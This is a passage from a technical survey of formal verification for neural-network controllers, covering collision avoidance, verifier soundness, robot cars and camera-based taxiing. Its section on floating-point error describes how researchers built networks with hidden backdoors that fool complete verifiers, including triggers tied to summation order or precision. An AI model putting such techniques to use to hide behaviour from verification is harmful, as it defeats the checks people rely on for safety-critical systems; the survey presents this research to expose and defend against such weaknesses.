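The forward analysis is more relevant for a system that always switches on in time. VerSAILLE is more relevant if the sensors detect an intruder late, or if the pilot has ignored earlier advisories and the encounter has left its expected course.

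The forward proof and VerSAILLE each cover pilot behavior that the other doesn't. With the full variation of 5 ft/s², the forward proof covers climbs as gentle as 7.2 ft/s², which is below VerSAILLE's minimum. VerSAILLE also covers a pilot who climbs much harder than necessary.

Ignoring later corrections probably accounts for some of VerSAILLE's counterexamples, but the 2019 study by Julian and colleagues suggests it doesn't account for all of them. That study allowed corrections, used networks of the same size as VerSAILLE's, and still found thousands of counterexamples. Like VerSAILLE, it didn't check whether the system could reach the counterexample states. Neither Julian and Kochenderfer nor Teuber and colleagues ran their method on the other's networks, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the networks.

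### Intruders that maneuver

All these safe regions assume an intruder that flies straight. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) treats the encounter as a game between two pilots. The ownship's pilot chooses an acceleration without knowing the intruder's, since ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration. The intruder may then change its vertical acceleration any number of times, as long as the acceleration never exceeds a maximum $c$. The proof must show that the ownship's pilot has a winning strategy, meaning a way of choosing accelerations that avoids a near mid-air collision whatever the intruder does.

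For a climb advisory, the strategy is to accelerate upward at $a + c$ until the ownship is climbing at the advised rate relative to the intruder, and then at $c$. The intruder can cancel at most $c$ of this, so the ownship gains height on the intruder at least as fast as in the original proof, and the safe region stays the same. If $c$ is an eighth of gravity, the pilot has to accelerate at three eighths of gravity instead of a quarter.

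The original theorem guarantees safety for any pilot who complies with the advisory. The game theorem shows only that some response works, and that response is stronger than the minimum assumed in ACAS X. The ownship may also be unable to sustain it, because the model limits both aircraft's accelerations but not their climb rates. An intruder that accelerates upward at an eighth of gravity for 20 seconds adds 4,800 feet per minute to its climb rate, and the ownship has to match that increase.

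In another version, the intruder controls how fast the horizontal gap closes, up to a maximum, but cannot turn back to chase the ownship. The safe region must then be safe for every closing speed up to that maximum. In the earlier example of an ownship in level flight, the limit stays at 236 feet if the maximum is 500 feet per second, because a slower approach only gives the ownship more time to climb.

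Cleaveland and colleagues also extended the safeable condition to an intruder that maneuvers vertically, but left horizontal maneuvers for future work. KeYmaera X, the successor to KeYmaera, checked the proofs in 18 seconds for the simplest model and in 23 to 30 minutes for the two safeable ones. The proofs are about advisories in general, and the paper doesn't compare the new regions with the ACAS X table or with any network.

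Later work has applied the same logic to other systems. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) starts from a rule that lets a car choose any velocity that keeps it out of a forbidden area until the next decision. Proving the rule safe covers infinitely many controllers, but showing that a particular network obeys the rule takes a further step. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) connects this approach with reachability. It starts from zonotopes, a type of set that reachability programs use to enclose a system's possible states, and produces control rules with proofs in differential dynamic logic.

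For VerticalCAS, the correction method that Christensen and colleagues proposed in 2026 uses the original table as its standard, not a proved safe region. If that table has faults like those Jeannin and colleagues found in the ACAS X table, the method would preserve them.

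## When the deployed program differs from the verified one

Most network verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant binary digits, so they round the result of almost every operation. The network on the aircraft can therefore give a slightly different output from the network in the proof. The verifier also rounds, so its calculations can be wrong too.

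### Why the order of addition matters

Double precision, the 64-bit format, keeps 53 binary digits. Just above $2^{53}$ it can represent only even numbers. The sum $2^{53}+1$ lies halfway between two of them, and the standard rule rounds it to $2^{53}$. The result of adding three numbers then depends on the order:

$$(2^{53} + 1) + 1 = 2^{53}, \qquad 2^{53} + (1 + 1) = 2^{53} + 2.$$

Each unit in a network adds many products, and the order varies with the software library and the processor.

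Katz and colleagues used double precision in Reluplex because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. After every 5,000 pivots, their program measured the accumulated error and rebuilt its equations from the originals if the error exceeded one millionth. Most experiments needed two rebuilds or fewer, but these safeguards did not guarantee soundness. Many later programs have the same weakness. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, lists several that assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. They include α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 contest, and nnenum and NNV, which produced closed-loop proofs for ACAS Xu.

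### Attacks on a complete verifier

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on the Gurobi solver. They trained two image classifiers in the usual way for robust networks, one on handwritten digits (MNIST) and one on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They darkened each of 32 images per dataset until MIPVerify could only just prove the network robust on it. They then took the allowed variation that came closest to changing the network's answer and made random changes of up to 0.0000002 to its pixels, which range from 0 to 1.

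They ran this attack on five ways of computing the same network in the software library PyTorch. The table gives the number of images, out of 32, for which they found a variation that MIPVerify had ruled out.

| Implementation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
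| Graphics card, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, most often with the Winograd method, which is faster but has larger rounding errors. Jia and Rinard chose the brightness to leave almost no margin, so these are not failure rates for ordinary images. CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses looser bounds, proved the network robust on 29 of the 32 original digits but on none of the darkened ones. The looser bounds gave some protection against rounding errors, though Jia and Rinard could still make CROWN give a wrong result by designing the network themselves.

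Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, also designed the network. Its central unit computes $\omega - \omega + 1$ for about half of all inputs, where $\omega$ is larger than $2^{53}$. The running network subtracts first and gets 1. The solver inside MIPVerify computes $\omega + 1 - \omega$ instead, gets 0, and treats the unit as never switching on. Zombori and colleagues tested MIPVerify with three solvers on 500 versions of the network, using 17 values of $\omega$ for each, and it gave the wrong answer every time.

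Such a large weight is easy to spot, so they replaced it with a product of ordinary weights spread over 20 or 50 extra layers. With 20 layers, each weight only needs to be about 6.5. The disguised networks misled MIPVerify with each of the three solvers in at least 92% of cases for the smallest $\omega$, and in every case for larger values.

They then built the unit into a digit classifier as a backdoor, a hidden feature that changes the network's behaviour when a trigger is present. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network adds one to its answer, so it reads a 3 as a 4. Verification allowed each pixel to change by 0.1, which is enough to set off the trigger in any image. MIPVerify should therefore have reported all test images as vulnerable, but it reported only 4.38%, the same as for the network without the backdoor.

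Zombori and colleagues also found a defence against the backdoor: randomly changing every weight by about one part in a billion before verification. This leaves normal accuracy unchanged but disrupts the exact cancellation of $\omega$. The backdoor stops working in about half of cases. In a network where it still worked, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of test images.

### Networks that respond to the machine they run on

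The attack by Zombori and colleagues exploits rounding inside the verifier. A verifier can block this attack by always rounding its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity showed in 2025 that this is not enough. As Murray describes their work, they planted backdoors triggered by the execution environment, such as summation order or precision, rather than by the input. For example, a classifier can behave correctly on two machines and swap its two classes on a third. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

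Slides from Continental (2026), an automotive company, use the sum above to show how a correct interval can miss the deployed result. Adding from left to right with outward rounding gives the interval from $2^{53}$ to $2^{53}+4$, which contains both possible results. A verifier that adds the two ones first needs no rounding and gets an interval containing only $2^{53}+2$, the correct real-number answer. A deployed machine that adds from left to right gets $2^{53}$, which lies outside that interval.

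A simple switch could be a unit that adds $2^{53}$, 1, 1 and $-2^{53}$. It outputs 0 if it adds from left to right, and 2 if it adds the ones first. The rest of the network can behave differently depending on the result. The same unit can detect precision, because in the 32-bit format the result is 0 even when the ones are added first.

No test on the verifier's own machine is guaranteed to reveal such a backdoor. Testing on the aircraft's hardware could reveal it, but only if that hardware always performs the operations in the same order. On parallel hardware, the order can change from one run to the next.

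### Networks that nobody built to deceive

Murray's experiments with a robustness certifier suggest that rounding rarely matters for ordinary networks. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant $L$, a limit on how fast the gap between two of the network's scores can change as the input changes. An image is robust to changes of size $\varepsilon$ if the highest score exceeds every other score by more than $L\varepsilon$. The certifier calculates this in exact fractions, and its developers formally verified the program. Its guarantee still depends on the assumption that the network itself doesn't round.

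Murray searched for failures in three normally trained image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic. The search found failures only for image changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in size. At the certifier's standard sizes, 0.141 to 0.3, it found none for any certified test image.

Murray then altered the networks. In the digit classifier, he added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in 32-bit arithmetic it multiplies the rounding errors by about a million. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates (0.25%) were false. For the corresponding networks on the other two datasets, at least 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates were false.

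Small rounding errors can change a collision-avoidance network's advisory only where the two best scores are almost equal. One changed advisory can still affect the rest of an encounter, as happened when nnenum and NNV analysed the same ACAS Xu scenarios. But in most of the proofs so far, rounding is probably a smaller risk than the assumptions about pilots, sensors and intruders. Rounding is a serious risk when the network's supplier has a reason to deceive the certifier.

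Numerical problems can also occur without an attacker. Jia and Rinard cite reports that MIPVerify returned "not a number" for some pruned networks, which developers had made smaller by removing connections.

### Bugs in the verifiers

Some false proofs come from ordinary programming errors. To find them, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks in *SoundnessBench* to be robust almost everywhere but to fail at inputs chosen in advance. They kept 206 of these counterexamples that strong automated attacks failed to find. Any program that claims to prove a network robust in one of these cases must be wrong.

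Three well-known verifiers have reported false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so for networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces small patches of an image with their averages. Both compute bounds with the same library, which was wrongly written as if neighbouring patches never overlapped or left gaps. The developers have since fixed it. The 2023 version of Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, gave false proofs for 19 of 20 vision-transformer cases. Its developers suspected a problem in how it used the Gurobi solver but did not find the exact cause. In that year's contest, the same version had reported proofs for every case in a vision-transformer benchmark, which later turned out to be unsound.

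Disagreements between programs in the annual contest can expose such errors, but the rules for settling them are imperfect. According to Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, the contest takes a majority vote when programs disagree because of numerical tolerances. If no program finds a valid counterexample, the organisers treat the property as true. The pooling bug shows a weakness in voting, since two programs that share a library can make the same mistake.

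*SoundnessBench* became part of the contest. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) states that every case in the contest version has a counterexample. Zhou and colleagues had included cases without planted counterexamples in the original benchmark so that developers could not assume every case had one.

Troxell and colleagues built the opposite test, networks that are robust by construction. In one design, the score of the correct class is a positive constant plus an average of terms of the form

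$$\max(0, s+b) - \max(0, s+c), \qquad b > c,$$

while every other class scores zero. No term can be negative, so the correct class always wins. A program that bounds the two ReLUs separately can miss this and fail to find a proof, but if it reports a counterexample, it is wrong. With tests of this kind, Troxell and colleagues found several problems with numerical tolerances and one programming bug in popular verifiers.

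Another option is to verify the network's source code with general-purpose software verifiers, which can model floating-point arithmetic exactly. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight such verifiers on 912 small programs with known answers. On average, the verifiers were right on 11% of the programs, wrong on 3%, and gave no verdict on the rest, so about one verdict in five was wrong.

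### Certificates that a small program can check

A verifier doesn't have to be free of bugs if it produces a proof that a simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added this feature to Marabou. Each proof is a tree that branches wherever the verifier split a ReLU during its search. Each branch ends with a list of multipliers that combine the remaining constraints into a contradiction.

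The earlier proof that the two-ReLU network's output stays below 1.5 for inputs from 0 to 1 gives a short example. The checker first confirms that $f_1 = x$ and $f_2 \le 0$ for these inputs. It then adds up the constraints, including the supposed violation $y \ge 1.5$, each with multiplier 1:

$$1.5 \le y, \quad y = f_1 + f_2, \quad f_1 = x, \quad f_2 \le 0, \quad x \le 1 \;\Rightarrow\; 1.5 \le 1.$$

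Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. Finding them may take hours, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

In the 2022 tests, Marabou proved 113 properties. All 113 verdicts were right, but some of the certificates were wrong, probably because of rounding. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's built-in checker also uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can have the same problem. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a language in which developers can prove that the checker is correct. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses exact fractions and shows that a contradiction never needs more than $d+1$ constraints,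 where $d$ is the number of variables.

Certificates can still be very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of units. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), another limitation was that Marabou could produce certificates for only some of its features.

An exact checker would have stopped the attack by Zombori and colleagues, because a false statement about the real-number network has no valid certificate. It would not stop the attack by Szász and colleagues, because the deployed program can behave differently from the real-number network even when the proof about that network is correct.

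### Allowing for rounding, or removing it

A proof must account for the network's own rounding errors to cover the deployed program. Murray computes a limit $D$ on how far rounding can change the gap between two scores, for any input within $\varepsilon$ of the image. The winning score must then lead by more than $L\varepsilon + D$. The table compares this method with GPUPoly, a part of the verifier ERAN that also accounts for rounding. It shows the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly and each program certified.

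| Dataset | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, 32-bit | GPUPoly, exact arithmetic | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 0.02 |

The two programs certify against different sets of changes, so the fair comparison is how far each one's certified percentage falls when it accounts for rounding. GPUPoly loses nearly all of its certifications on two of the three datasets. Murray also tested a version of GPUPoly that underestimates its rounding errors, and it still certified only 17.49% and 3.00% on those two. In 64-bit arithmetic, neither program loses any certifications.

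Murray's method correctly certifies nothing for the networks with the added million. A theorem prover checked the theory, but the certifier is an unverified Python program. The method also doesn't yet cover specialised hardware that combines or reorders operations. According to the Continental slides, two new verifiers can handle changes in the order of addition and detect the backdoors triggered by the machine the network runs on. This work was still awaiting publication in February 2026.

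Integer networks avoid the problem, because integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as the numbers don't overflow. Jia and Rinard describe a way to get the same effect with floating-point hardware. If every weight is a multiple of $s_1$ and every unit's output is a multiple of $s_0$, each exact sum of products is a multiple of $s_0 s_1$. For example, if both are 1/16, the exact sums are multiples of 1/256. Rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of 1/256 then recovers the exact sum on any machine, as long as the computed sum is off by less than 1/512.

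Rounding inputs to a grid, as Jia and Rinard later proposed, offers another way to account for rounding errors in small controllers. If engineers run the network on every grid point, using the flight software and flight computer, the results already include the computer's rounding errors. This works only if the computer always performs the operations in the same order.

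## Robots, cars and camera-guided aircraft: proofs compared with real behaviour

Testing a collision-avoidance proof in reality would mean flying two aircraft at each other, but researchers can let a small robot car crash. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) verified neural controllers for a one-tenth-scale racing car and then used them to drive the car.

### A racing car with a laser sensor

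The car drives around a square loop of hallways, with a right turn at each corner. Its lidar sensor sends out 1,081 laser beams and measures how far each one travels before it hits something. The network uses 21 of these distances to choose a steering angle ten times a second. Ivanov and colleagues trained it in a simulated hallway by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a reward.

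The dynamics model tracks the car's position, speed and heading. It assumes a constant throttle, which gives a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second. It calculates the length of each ray from the positions of the walls. The property requires a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the hallway to stay at least 0.3 metres from every wall for seven seconds, long enough for one turn.

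Ivanov and colleagues used Verisig, a reachability program, and cut the starting range into slices half a centimetre wide, or thinner if the proof failed. They trained 12 networks with 21 rays, each with two hidden layers of 64 or 128 units, and Verisig verified seven of them. For a network with 41 rays, it finished 98 of 100 slices and was still running on the other two after 24 hours. It could not verify either of the two networks with 61 rays.

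The networks took only about a tenth of the computing time. Most of the difficulty came from rays near a corner. If the car's position is uncertain, such a ray could hit any of several walls, and Verisig has to follow each possibility separately.

The researchers then drove the car in a real hallway of the same dimensions, making ten seven-second runs with each of the 12 networks. They did this once with most of the reflective surfaces covered and once with the hallway as it was.

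| Networks | Crashes, surfaces covered | Crashes, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 7 verified | 6 of 70 (9%) | 23 of 70 (33%) |
| 5 not verified | 5 of 50 (10%) | 21 of 50 (42%) |
| All 12 | 11 of 120 (9%) | 44 of 120 (37%) |

A car steered by one verified network crashed in all ten runs when the researchers left shiny surfaces uncovered. The proofs were still correct, because they applied only to a lidar that always measures the distance to the wall. When a real ray bounces off a shiny surface, the sensor often detects nothing, and the car steers toward the apparent gap. Covering the surfaces did not remove all of these faults, and the remaining ones also caused crashes.

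In the covered hallway, the networks that Verisig could not verify did about as well as those it could, although Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification there is strongly correlated with safe driving. Ease of verification was a better guide to how the networks behaved in the uncovered hallway. The five networks verified with half-centimetre slices crashed in 5 of 50 runs there, while the two that needed thinner slices crashed in 18 of 20. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a network needing thin slices is more sensitive to small changes in its inputs. The training method could also explain the difference, since one reinforcement-learning algorithm produced all five networks in the first group and another produced both in the second.

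The researchers reproduced the crashes in simulation by deleting five rays around the turn. With those rays missing, the network that had failed all ten uncovered runs was safe in only 24% of simulated runs, compared with 75% and 83% for two of the sturdier networks. The researchers tried but failed to train a network that could cope with missing rays.

### Adding the missing rays to the model

In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) returned to the same car and added the faults to the model. They used 115 recorded runs to train a network that predicts, from the car's position and heading, which rays will go missing. They also trained a "denoiser", a network meant to restore the correct distances before the controller receives them.

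They proved that, with both networks in the loop, one of the earlier controllers takes the turn safely from anywhere in a 20-centimetre starting range. The proof needed 8,236 slices, which took about three hours each on average, or roughly 24,600 hours of computing in total.

This proof covers reflections, but only those the fault model predicts. The model reproduced every ray correctly in 87% of the recorded scans. It was trained on those same scans, because the researchers had too few runs to set any aside for testing. They also compared simulated and real driving for four controllers, without the denoiser.

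| Controller | Real runs without a crash | Simulated runs without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 88% |
| 2 (the one verified) | 90% | 92% |
| 3 | 90% | 98% |
| 4 | 0% | 29% |

The simulated results were better than the real ones in all four cases. With only ten real runs per controller, the first three differences could be chance, but the fourth is less likely to be. Waite and colleagues left testing the verified car on real hardware to future work. The fault model is specific to one hallway, so a hallway with different surfaces would need new recordings.

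### Why "all images" cannot be written down

Controllers that rely on cameras are harder to verify. TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway or taxiway using a camera on the wing. A neural network takes each image and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it is heading. A simple controller then turns these estimates into a steering command.

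A proof about TaxiNet has to cover a set of possible inputs. For ACAS Xu, researchers could describe that set with a range for each of five numbers, but an image contains far more numbers, one for each colour of each pixel. Păsăreanu and colleagues put the number of possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels at $256^{1000 \times 600 \times 3}$, which has more than four million digits.

Almost all of these images are random noise. No network can find the centreline in noise, so a proof that covered every combination of pixels would fail, and the failure would be irrelevant because the camera never takes such pictures. The proof should cover only the images that a camera could take from a given position. As Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, point out, that would require a definition of every pixel pattern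 that looks like a runway. (This is Sydney Katz; Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.)

A local robustness proof doesn't need the definition, because it covers only small changes to the pixels of one photograph. But a shadow or a skid mark changes some pixels by a large amount, so the proof doesn't cover it.

### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. One, the generator, produces images, and the other learns to distinguish them from the training images. The generator takes four numbers as input. Two are the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. The other two, called latent variables, account for other differences between images from the same position, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible.

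They then connected the generator's output to TaxiNet's input. The combined network has only four inputs, so ordinary verification programs can handle it. They divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering command in each cell, and computed the reachable set much as Julian and Kochenderfer had done for HorizontalCAS.

This required shrinking colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grayscale images of 8 by 16, and replacing the original generator with a smaller network that imitates it (*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, 2024). The 10,000 training images came from the flight simulator X-Plane and showed a 200-metre stretch of one runway.

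For starting positions up to 10 metres from the centreline and headings up to 10 degrees off, the reachable set shrank to a small area near the centre within 16 seconds. A separate analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from most starting states, but was inconclusive when the aircraft starts near the edge pointing outward.

The guarantee covers every image that the small generator can produce with both latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8. The original range was −1 to 1, but Katz and colleagues narrowed it after their first verification results led them to unrealistic images near the ends. To check that the generator still covered enough, they measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image it could produce. This is a reasonable test of whether the generator has learned its training data, but it can't detect conditions missing from that data. The researchers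 left other weather and other times of day to future work.

### Failures in a flight simulator

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, varied the weather and the time of day. They connected a version of TaxiNet to X-Plane, which drew the camera images and simulated the aircraft's motion, and ran more than 4,000 random 30-second tests. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and had to come within 1.5 metres of it in the first 10 seconds and stay there.

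The original system met this requirement in barely half of the runs. TaxiNet performed badly in the dim light of early morning, and it veered off the runway where a crossing runway hid the markings. Its performance also fluctuated on clear afternoons. The researchers suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which moves across the image after noon, and the fluctuations disappeared when they turned off shadows in the simulator.

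The researchers also repeated the failed runs using the aircraft's true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so the fault lay in the network, not the controller. Retraining the network on new images helped.

| Version of TaxiNet | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
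| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images of the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version did better at the intersection but worse than the other two retrained versions along the rest of the runway. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is too high for a safety-critical system.

These tests prove nothing about conditions that the researchers did not simulate. The percentages depend on how often the researchers chose each condition. They made every time between 6 am and 6 pm equally likely and included rain in a third of the runs. The failures don't refute the proof by Katz and colleagues, who analysed a different version of TaxiNet. But the failures came from shadows, dim light and a runway intersection, and these kinds of variation may be missing from the training data of a generator trained on one stretch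 of runway.

### Turning error rates into a probability

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, left images out of the proof and instead counted TaxiNet's mistakes on 11,108 images with known positions. To keep the model small, they sorted headings into three classes and distances from the centreline into five. TaxiNet classified headings as follows.

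| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They combined these rates with simple rules for the controller and the aircraft's motion to build a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present one. PRISM, a program that analyses such models, then calculated the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees from the taxiway's direction.

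The first two steps show how a dangerous turn can build up. An aircraft in the centre and heading straight should keep going straight, but TaxiNet often sees it as heading left. With the published rates, the controller turns right by mistake with probability 0.266. The aircraft is now heading right, and the probability that the controller turns it right again is 0.037. In this coarse model, a second right turn exceeds the 35-degree limit, so the probability of exceeding it within two steps is

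$$0.266 \times 0.037 \approx 0.01.$$

PRISM takes less than a tenth of a second to do a similar calculation over 30 steps. But the rates are estimated from a limited number of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a second program to calculate confidence intervals that account for this uncertainty, but it could not get beyond four steps in two hours.

They also added a runtime monitor that checks for patterns inside the network associated with large errors. If the monitor rejects an image, the system takes another, and it stops after several rejections in a row. About 82% of the images passed, and the network classified 76% of headings correctly on those, compared with 70% on all images. This reduced the calculated risk of an accident.

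The guarantee is a probability of failure over a fixed number of steps. It assumes that the test images are independent samples of what the camera will see and that the mix of conditions doesn't change. The Markov chain also treats the error at each step as independent of earlier errors, which is probably too optimistic. When the aircraft is heading right, TaxiNet classifies it as straight with probability 0.377. If these errors were independent, the probability of three in a row would be $0.377^3$, or about 5%. But if a shadow causes the first error, it will probably still be there for the next two images, and the true figure could be as high as 38%.

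Changing light can make the average error rates misleading as well. In Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, TaxiNet classified 91.25% of headings correctly on bright images but only 53.87% on dark ones. Watson and colleagues therefore built a separate Markov chain for each condition and joined them in sequence. If the aircraft taxis first in bright light and then in the dark, its total probability of failure is

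$$x \cdot b_1 + (xA_1) \cdot b_2.$$

Here $x$ lists the probabilities of the starting states, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ give the probability of failure from each state in the bright and dark stretches. The term $xA_1$ gives the probability of reaching the end of the bright stretch in each state without a failure. The paper also derives rules that limit the total risk when the order of the conditions is unknown. Someone still has to list the conditions and collect representative images for each.

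### Emergency braking from colour images

The latent variables in a GAN have no physical meaning, so a pilot can't tell which weather a proof for values from −0.8 to 0.8 covers. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) trained an image model whose extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, so a range for each input describes a specific set of conditions.

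The researchers applied their verification method to a car that has to brake before it reaches a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance to the obstacle from 32-by-32-pixel camera images, and another chooses how hard to brake, 20 times a second. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells.

| Images | Image model | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Undecided | GPU-hours |
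|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale | an earlier GAN | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | the new model | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The method in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* had left 38% of the grayscale cells undecided. Almost all the undecided cells in the colour version are ones that Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed. A cell counts as a failure if the car fails from even one sampled starting state in it, so some failure cells also contain safe states.

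The complete result is for the GAN, the less realistic of the two image models. On a standard measure of how well an image preserves a scene's structure, where 1 is a perfect match, the GAN scored 0.449 and the new colour model scored 0.823. The GAN gets the average brightness right but loses most of the scene's structure.

The colour result also depends on a change to the car's distance estimator. The published benchmark uses an attention network, which is difficult to verify. Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a smaller convolutional network that is easier to verify but less accurate, with an average error of 0.38 metres instead of 0.17. In about ten GPU-hours, they could verify 120 cells with the smaller network and only 10 with the original.

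All the images came from a driving simulator. Akinwande and colleagues state that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces".

### Certificates for unlimited time

The racing-car proofs cover seven seconds, but a cruise control has to be safe however long the trip is, as *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* points out. One way to remove the time limit is to find a certificate, a function of the state whose properties can be checked one step at a time. Researchers often train a second neural network as the certificate.

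Let $f(x)$ be the state one step after $x$, with the neural controller in charge. A Lyapunov function $V$ shows that the system settles at a target state, written here as 0:

$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ V(f(x)) < V(x) \ \text{ for all } x \ne 0.$$

$V$ works like a measure of the distance still to go, which falls at every step. A barrier function $B$ shows instead that the system never crosses a boundary:

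$$B(x) \le 0 \ \text{ for every starting state}, \qquad B(x) > 0 \ \text{ for every unsafe state},$$
$$B(x) \le 0 \;\Rightarrow\; B(f(x)) \le 0.$$

The condition $B(x) \le 0$ is an invariant, like the condition $p \ge s^2/2B$ that people derived by hand in the car-following example. There, $B$ stood for the strongest braking.

Suppose an aircraft is $x$ metres from the centreline and its controller removes a fifth of that distance at each step, so that $f(x) = 0.8x$. Then $V(x) = |x|$ is a Lyapunov function, because it falls by a fifth at every step. The two-ReLU network that illustrated Reluplex computes $V$. If the aircraft starts within 5 metres of the centreline and the runway edges are 10 metres from it, $B(x) = |x| - 5$ is a barrier function, because it is at most 0 at the start and at least 5 at or beyond the edges, and an aircraft within 5 metres of the centreline will be within 4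 metres after the next step.

Checking a learned certificate is an open-loop problem, since each condition involves at most one step. The verifier has to analyse the controller, the dynamics model and two copies of the certificate together, one for $x$ and one for $f(x)$. The conditions also have to hold throughout the region the certificate covers, and checking this takes much more computation as the number of state variables grows.

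The systems researchers have verified this way are small. The networks in the cersyve benchmark, which tests barrier conditions of this kind, have at most six inputs and about 4,000 parameters. Continuous time is harder, because the verifier has to bound how fast the certificate changes, which is its slope multiplied by the system's speed. In 2024, *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* reported that no one had scaled this kind of verification beyond simple linear control functions. Waite and colleagues note that researchers have learned barrier functions directly from camera images, but without worst-case guarantees.

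### Carrying a measured error into the proof

The certificate for the taxiing aircraft assumes that the controller knows $x$ exactly. Suppose instead that the camera network estimates the distance as $x + v$, where $v$ is an error of at most $\eta$ metres. The controller removes a fifth of the estimated distance, so

$$x' = x - 0.2(x + v) = 0.8x - 0.2v, \qquad |x'| \le 0.8|x| + 0.2\eta.$$

An aircraft that starts within 5 metres of the centreline stays within 5 metres if $\eta$ is at most 5. Its distance from the centreline is certain to shrink only while it is greater than $\eta$, so the proof shows only that the aircraft gets within $\eta$ of the centreline.

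*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) removes the need to model the camera in the proof. It works backward from the safety property to the weakest condition the perception network must meet, which in this example is an error of at most 5 metres. It then proposes a runtime monitor for the network's outputs. The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, however, so it can't measure the error directly and has to rely on the outputs.

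Păsăreanu and colleagues had proposed a similar division in 2018, using the example of a car approaching a traffic light. One proof would show that the car stops within three seconds once the network reports a red light, and another would show that the network recognises red lights. The second proof could cover only images close to known examples.

A limit chosen by hand makes the proof depend on a guess. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, measure it instead. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for finding a limit that a new measurement will probably not exceed. The researchers record $N$ runs of the system and note the largest perception error in each. They sort these errors and take as $\eta$ the one at position

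$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

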